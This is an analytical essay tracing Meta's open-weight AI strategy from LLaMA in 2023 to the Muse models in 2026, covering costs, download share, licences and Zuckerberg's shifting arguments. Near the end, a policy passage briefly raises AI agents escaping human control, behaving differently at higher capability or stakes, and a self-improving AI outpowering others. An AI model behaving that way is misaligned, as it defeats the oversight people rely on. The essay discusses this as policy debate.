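The four finished LLaMA models took about 1.8 million chip-hours to train, or $3.5 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The whole project took roughly 7.4 million chip-hours, or $15 million at the same price. The saving would be at least 20 times the project's cost, or at least ten times if the price were $4 an hour.

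But a better way to run language models would make only part of Meta's spending more efficient, since most of it went on ranking systems, ordinary computing and buildings. If language models accounted for a tenth of capital expenditure, saving 1 per cent of that would be $30–33 million, about twice the cost of the project.

Training cost is also a poor measure of what Meta risked by sharing, because the company wanted a language model for its own apps and would have paid for one anyway. The cost of sharing is the work of preparing a release plus any business that Meta loses to companies using its model. Meta's advertising revenue was running at about $112 billion a year, so losing 1 per cent of it would reduce revenue by $1.1 billion, more than three times the larger saving. There is no evidence that LLaMA caused such a loss, but the case for sharing depends more on how much revenue Meta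 would lose than on the price of training.

### Whether the industry standardised on Meta's models

For a while many developers did choose Meta's models, much as Zuckerberg had expected. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. In August 2024, 44 per cent of the new models that developers derived from these, mostly by fine-tuning, were based on Meta's Llama models.

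By February 2026 Llama's share had fallen to 11 per cent, and Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 69 per cent. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, when each had about 325 million. By March 2026 it had 942 million to Llama's 476 million.

Downloads are a rough guide to use. An automated test can download the same small model thousands of times, while a company that copies a large one to its own servers may count once. Small models also attract the most downloads, and Alibaba publishes many of them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, corrected for some of this by counting each user once a day and ignoring downloads of models more than a year old. They covered all kinds of AI models, including image generators, and found the same trend. Among models made between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers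 had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American ones 15.8 per cent, while unaffiliated users and international groups had more than half.

Meta's share fell more steeply on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of the text open models handled there went from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later, though zero means only that no Meta model was among the ten most used that month. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's figures but decided that its users and choice of models were too limited.

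Quality probably explains a good part of the change. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days before each open model's release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reported that Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open model in October, though behind the best Chinese ones. He also observed that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so Meta might win some developers back with a better model.

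Developers could leave Llama quickly because changing models is fairly easy. Joel Spolsky made a similar point about hardware in Joel on Software. He could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it would work at once, but even a free alternative to Microsoft Office was hard to adopt because people had to learn it. Language models are closer to the hard drive, since most of them take in text and return text. They are therefore good candidates to become cheap commodities, but it is also hard for any one company's model to remain the standard. PyTorch has lasted longer partly because developers who leave it have to rewrite their code.

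Meta's influence on how others build models has outlasted its lead in downloads. In its first technical report on Qwen, in 2023, Alibaba described adopting LLaMA's approach with some modifications. Models built in similar ways can share software and benefit from the same improvements to chips, so Meta can still gain from work on a competitor's model. That is closer to what Zuckerberg described than the download figures suggest. However, he argued that openness would keep Meta's products at the leading edge, and Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models.

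The complement did become cheap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the price of using a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Open weights, competition from closed models and better chips all contributed. Meta and its advertisers benefit from lower prices whoever makes the models, so Meta has less reason to pay for open ones itself. But if it relies on other developers, they may charge more or stop releasing their weights. In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its price for generated text by 2.3 to 4.6 times. Other companies can still run the weights it has already released, which limits how much it can charge.

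## How his case changed from July 2023 to late 2026

On 18 July 2023, less than three months after the April call, Meta released Llama 2 and allowed companies to build products on it. In April, Zuckerberg had expected the industry to standardise on Meta's models even though LLaMA's licence kept companies from using them. The new licence mostly resolved that contradiction, though it did not cover the largest companies.

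### Llama 2 and the cloud companies

Zuckerberg put the case to investors again on 26 July. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), he cited PyTorch and the Open Compute Project, as he had in April, and looked forward to outsiders' improvements to Llama 2. He was more specific about savings than before, saying he hoped Meta could spend less on infrastructure to run its models. He also argued that open software is more secure because more people examine it and find its faults, though this applies better to code than to model weights.

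Meta's partner for the Llama 2 launch was Microsoft, one of the three companies Zuckerberg had contrasted with Meta in April. He told analysts that the largest companies would not get Llama 2 free. MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 2Q'23 Earnings Update* (2023) quotes him as saying that if Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold access to it, that was something "we should get some portion of the revenue for". He expected little money from this in the near term and had no plan to build a public cloud, according to Investment Wiki's notes on the call. Meta still had no cloud service, but it did take a percentage of what some hosting companies earned from Llama, according to a court filing that became public in March 2025.

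The licence did not mention cloud services, but it required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse. TikTok was well over that limit, so the clause gave Meta some protection against the danger Zuckerberg had left out in April, that a rival social network would build on its model. Meta also barred users from training other language models on Llama 2's output. Because of such restrictions, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, wrote that month that Llama 2 did not qualify, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*.

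### What Meta would lose

Zuckerberg gave investors the fullest version of his case on 1 February 2024. He acknowledged that some people wondered how Meta benefited from open-sourcing the results of research that used so much computing power. In MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, he counts the Llama models as general infrastructure, like PyTorch, and says Meta keeps its product implementations proprietary. His April 2023 argument relied on treating the models as infrastructure, but he had not said so as plainly then.

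He also addressed what Meta might lose by sharing Llama. He said Meta usually had unique data and product features, so sharing the model "doesn't reduce our main advantage", according to AllMind's *META Q4 2023 Earnings Call*. Constellation Research quotes two further reasons: turning a model into a product takes significant work, and other open models would be available anyway. The last reason was sound, since a rival denied Llama could have used another open model. But it also raised the question of why Meta should pay to train a model when others would give theirs away, and an analyst eventually asked him that.

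Zuckerberg also said that openness helps Meta recruit because researchers want to work on open systems that many people will use. This is plausible but hard to measure. Investment Wiki's notes on the July 2023 call already list this benefit. Hiring was still expensive, and by July 2025 Susan Li expected pay, including the cost of newly hired AI specialists, to be the second-largest cause of growth in expenses in 2026, according to Meta (2025).

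### When he would stop

In April 2024, as Meta released the first Llama 3 models, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Zuckerberg whether he would give away a model that had cost $10 billion. Zuckerberg said he would as long as it helped Meta. He said Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, so if outsiders made its models 10 per cent cheaper to run, it would save billions. This estimate, which assumed the 10 per cent, put a figure on the benefit he had described in April 2023.

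He told Patel he might stop releasing models openly if a qualitative change in what a model could do made its release irresponsible. He might also stop if the model itself became the product. The decision would then be harder because publishing the model would turn Meta's own product into a commodity, but he didn't think Meta had reached that point. He also said he had not committed to releasing everything, which was consistent with the "some of" in his April 2023 remarks.

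### The July 2024 essay

Three months later Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, including the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters. In an accompanying essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg made the same commercial case more precisely. In April 2023 he had said that Meta sold no cloud service. Now he wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue the way releasing a model would undercut a closed developer's. This premise is better because it explains OpenAI's behaviour as well as Google's.

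He also gave a reason for Meta to train its own models, which the April argument had lacked. Apple controls the iPhone, and Zuckerberg complained that its fees and rules had limited what Meta could build. He did not want to depend on a competitor again for something as important as AI. Meta could have avoided that by training a private model, but he argued that a model used by only one company would never attract the tools, specialised chips and integrations it needed to keep up. Several other developers had kept up without publishing their weights, so his argument better explains why sharing might help than why it was necessary.

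The rest of the essay was about the public interest. Zuckerberg wrote that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and would be safer because more people could inspect them. He also argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could keep deliberate misuse in check because they had the computing power to run more of them than criminals could. This argument works better for fraud or hacking, where defenders can respond with the same tools, than for biological weapons, because more computing power doesn't get a vaccine to every clinic before people fall ill.

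On China, he argued that closing American models would do little to keep them from China, since spies could steal files that fit on a thumb drive, and that openness suited American strengths. Stealing a model is still harder than downloading one, though. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military use. The model was small and dated, so the harm was probably slight, but Meta's terms forbade military use and had not prevented it. Within days, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

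### The July 2025 letter

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter saying he wanted everyone to have a personal version of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not name the concerns or say what would make him withhold a model. He also did not mention the policy Meta had published in February, under which it would hold back models that made catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks significantly easier.

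Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked Zuckerberg that afternoon whether his thinking had changed. Zuckerberg said it had not particularly changed, because Meta had always released some models and kept others. According to Meta's transcript, he then gave two reasons for caution besides safety. Some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could use them, and he wondered whether sharing those would be "primarily helping competitors". In April 2023 he had not mentioned helping competitors as a drawback, and in February 2024 he had called it a minor one.

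Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, led her Fortune report with the new caution. Whether it was a change depends on which of his earlier statements it is compared with. The letter fits his April 2023 statement to investors, which promised only "some" basic models. It fits less well with his 2024 essay, in which he said Llama had to stay open generation after generation to become the standard. In October 2025 he was still telling investors about "our approach of advancing open source AI" (Meta, 2025).

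### Muse Spark and the paid interface

Meta released its next important model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the weights. According to AllMind's *META Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Zuckerberg called it the first release from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which he had set up in 2025.

By the call of 29 July 2026, Meta was also selling access to an updated version through a public programming interface. Ross Sandler of Barclays, who had suggested paid interfaces in April 2023, now asked how a return to open source would fit with Meta's plans to make money from its models. Zuckerberg answered by briefly restating his April 2023 case that open source created useful feedback loops, because outsiders invested in Meta's infrastructure and contributed improvements. He added that Meta was "not dogmatic" and would release both open and closed models, as it had always said.

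He explained the pause differently from the year before. He said that an open model has to be good at many things, while a closed one can be uneven if it only serves the company's own products, and he had not wanted the extra work to slow the new laboratory down. This is reasonable for a group in its first year, but he was now treating openness as extra work to postpone, whereas in 2023 he had presented it as a way to stay at the leading edge. His explanation also doesn't quite fit Muse Spark, which Meta was already preparing to sell to outside developers and businesses with needs of their own.

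Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked whether Meta could stop developing its own advanced models if open ones kept spreading. Zuckerberg said no, because open models were weaker than the best closed ones and Meta could not be sure that other companies would keep releasing them or that governments would let Meta use them. He also denied that open models would hurt the paid interface, because somebody still had to own the computers and run the models efficiently.

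That answer is hard to reconcile with his original contrast between Meta and the cloud companies. If the profit comes from running models, then Amazon and Microsoft have a good reason to want free models too, and both had been hosting Llama. The answer also depends on Meta being able to run its models more cheaply than a specialist hosting company could run the same weights. If it can't, free copies will hold down its prices.

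### Whether Meta is now a cloud company

Meta's public position on selling computing capacity to outsiders changed within a year. In July 2025, Justin Post of Bank of America asked whether Meta might let outsiders use its data centres, and Li said the company was "not really thinking about" that. A year later, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was receiving many offers for its computing capacity at well above what it had paid (Meta, 2026). He called selling capacity a big opportunity but expected higher margins from selling "intelligence", meaning access to models and services built on them. He did not announce any sale of capacity on the call, and Meta was still renting some from other companies.

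The size of the investment probably explains the change. Meta spent $31.1 billion on capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026, about what it had planned for all of 2023. Li said that being flexible about business customers would help pay for the construction.

These businesses have so far made little difference to Meta's revenue. *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), 东方财富网's abridged Chinese translation of the October call, gives third-quarter advertising revenue of $63.1 billion out of a total of $64.6 billion, or 98 per cent, the same share as in early 2023. Other revenue from the apps was $1.1 billion, mostly from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. Judged by its income, Meta could still afford to give models away. But Zuckerberg could no longer say, as he had in 2024, that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and investors had begun to value the company partly on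 the chance that it would become one of its businesses.

### The August 2026 essay

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay of about 6,500 words, together with Muse Glimmer, a group of open models that Fortune (2026) described as designed to run on a laptop. Openness takes up a small part of the essay, although The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), made it the main subject. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* promises that the company "will resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its laboratory is running.

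Zuckerberg's main argument is about the balance of power. He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, justice would be fairer than it is today. He applies the same reasoning to computer security and business. He concludes that a single superintelligence could never be good for everyone, because people want different things. He therefore argues that safety comes from distributing the technology until people, companies and governments can check one another. He thinks the most dangerous outcome is for a leading laboratory to train powerful models and keep them for itself.

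This argument supports wide access, which doesn't require open weights. Meta could give everyone a superintelligent lawyer through an app, and in the essay Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people. Open weights give users more control, because a company can withdraw or alter an app. He had made that point to investors in July, when he said that businesses wanted control of their own destiny. In the essay he says only that open source empowers people and prevents centralisation.

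In his 2026 case, Zuckerberg barely mentions the commercial benefits he described in April 2023, but some of his policy requests would help Meta. He asks the United States to help American open models compete with foreign ones by easing restrictions on training data and protecting distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. Meta had forbidden people to do this with Llama 2 in 2023, but it dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024. By 2026, Meta had more to learn from other companies' models than it had when Llama was the leading open model.

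The table compares four of his statements.

| | Reasons for sharing | What Meta was releasing | Risks he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Outside improvements, common standards, lower costs | LLaMA, to approved researchers | None |
| July 2024 | The same, plus independence from rivals, safety, dispersed power and competition with China | Llama 3.1, including the largest version | Accidental harm, misuse by criminals and hostile states |
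| July 2025 | Spreading the benefits of superintelligence | No new model with the letter | Unspecified safety concerns; on the call, helping competitors |
| August 2026 | Balance of power, American leadership | Muse Glimmer, with a larger model to follow | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, tyranny, loss of control over AI |

### Objections to the balance of power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, had already rejected the central premise in 2025. He argued that superintelligent agents would absorb people's power instead of adding to it, because nobody can control a system that thinks and acts far faster than its supervisor. If he is right, giving everyone such an agent spreads the danger. Zuckerberg answers that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so once billions use and scrutinise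 them, developers will have solved the problem of making agents serve their users. But wide use shows only that people trust a product. An agent that is reliable with recipes and shopping could still behave differently when it is more capable or the stakes are higher.

Zuckerberg describes a case that his argument handles badly. He writes that an AI that improves its own efficiency might get a hundred times as much out of each unit of electricity, and so become more powerful than everyone else's systems combined. He proposes that Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies build enough computing capacity that most of it can serve people's own goals. The balance of power would then depend on a few very large companies choosing to maintain it. Copies of the model weights would not help much, because the people who hold them lack the computing capacity.

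He recommends humility about biological weapons because there is little history to go on, and says Meta should change its strategy if harmful cases appear. A company can change a closed model already in use, but if the model is open, it can change only the next release. He also proposes controlling dangerous materials and speeding up the approval of treatments, which would be useful whether models are open or closed.

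The most concrete new safeguard is that the independent directors on Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg writes that no one, including him, should make these decisions alone. This partly answers the senators who asked in June 2023 whether Meta had a policy for withholding models, but the essay does not include the criteria. Zuckerberg also holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors. In October the company announced a new class of non-voting shares that would help preserve his control. The decision also stays within the company, although Yoshua Bengio had wanted the government to make it.

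### Muse Spark Open and the October call

Meta followed Muse Glimmer on 15 October with Muse Spark Open, a much larger open-weight model. It has 816 billion parameters, twice as many as any Llama model Meta had released when Zuckerberg published his 2024 essay. It uses only 42 billion of them for each token, so it needs about a tenth of the computation that the largest Llama 3.1 did. But anyone running it must store all the parameters, which takes more than 400 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, far beyond what a laptop can handle. In July 2025 Zuckerberg had doubted the value of sharing models that few people could run, but Meta evidently did not treat size alone as a reason to keep a model closed.

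Muse Spark Open's licence limits use by large hosting companies and the military, so the model is not open source in the strict sense. Llama 2's rule for large companies let Meta claim part of their hosting revenue. Now that Meta sells access to its own models, a limit on hosting also protects it from competitors who could offer the same model for less.

Six days later, Zuckerberg told investors about Muse Wonder, which he called "our first frontier model" (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Meta did not release the model's weights. According to the translation in 东方财富网, Zuckerberg mentioned Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open in a list of recent releases, but in his prepared remarks he gave no commercial reason for making them open. He spent longer on a new division for business customers. He said that training is a large fixed cost, so a company with a leading model should sell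 as much high-margin use of it as it can. Meta would do this through its API, a coding product and other services. When Sandler asked about that kind of business in April 2023, Zuckerberg said it was too early to know.
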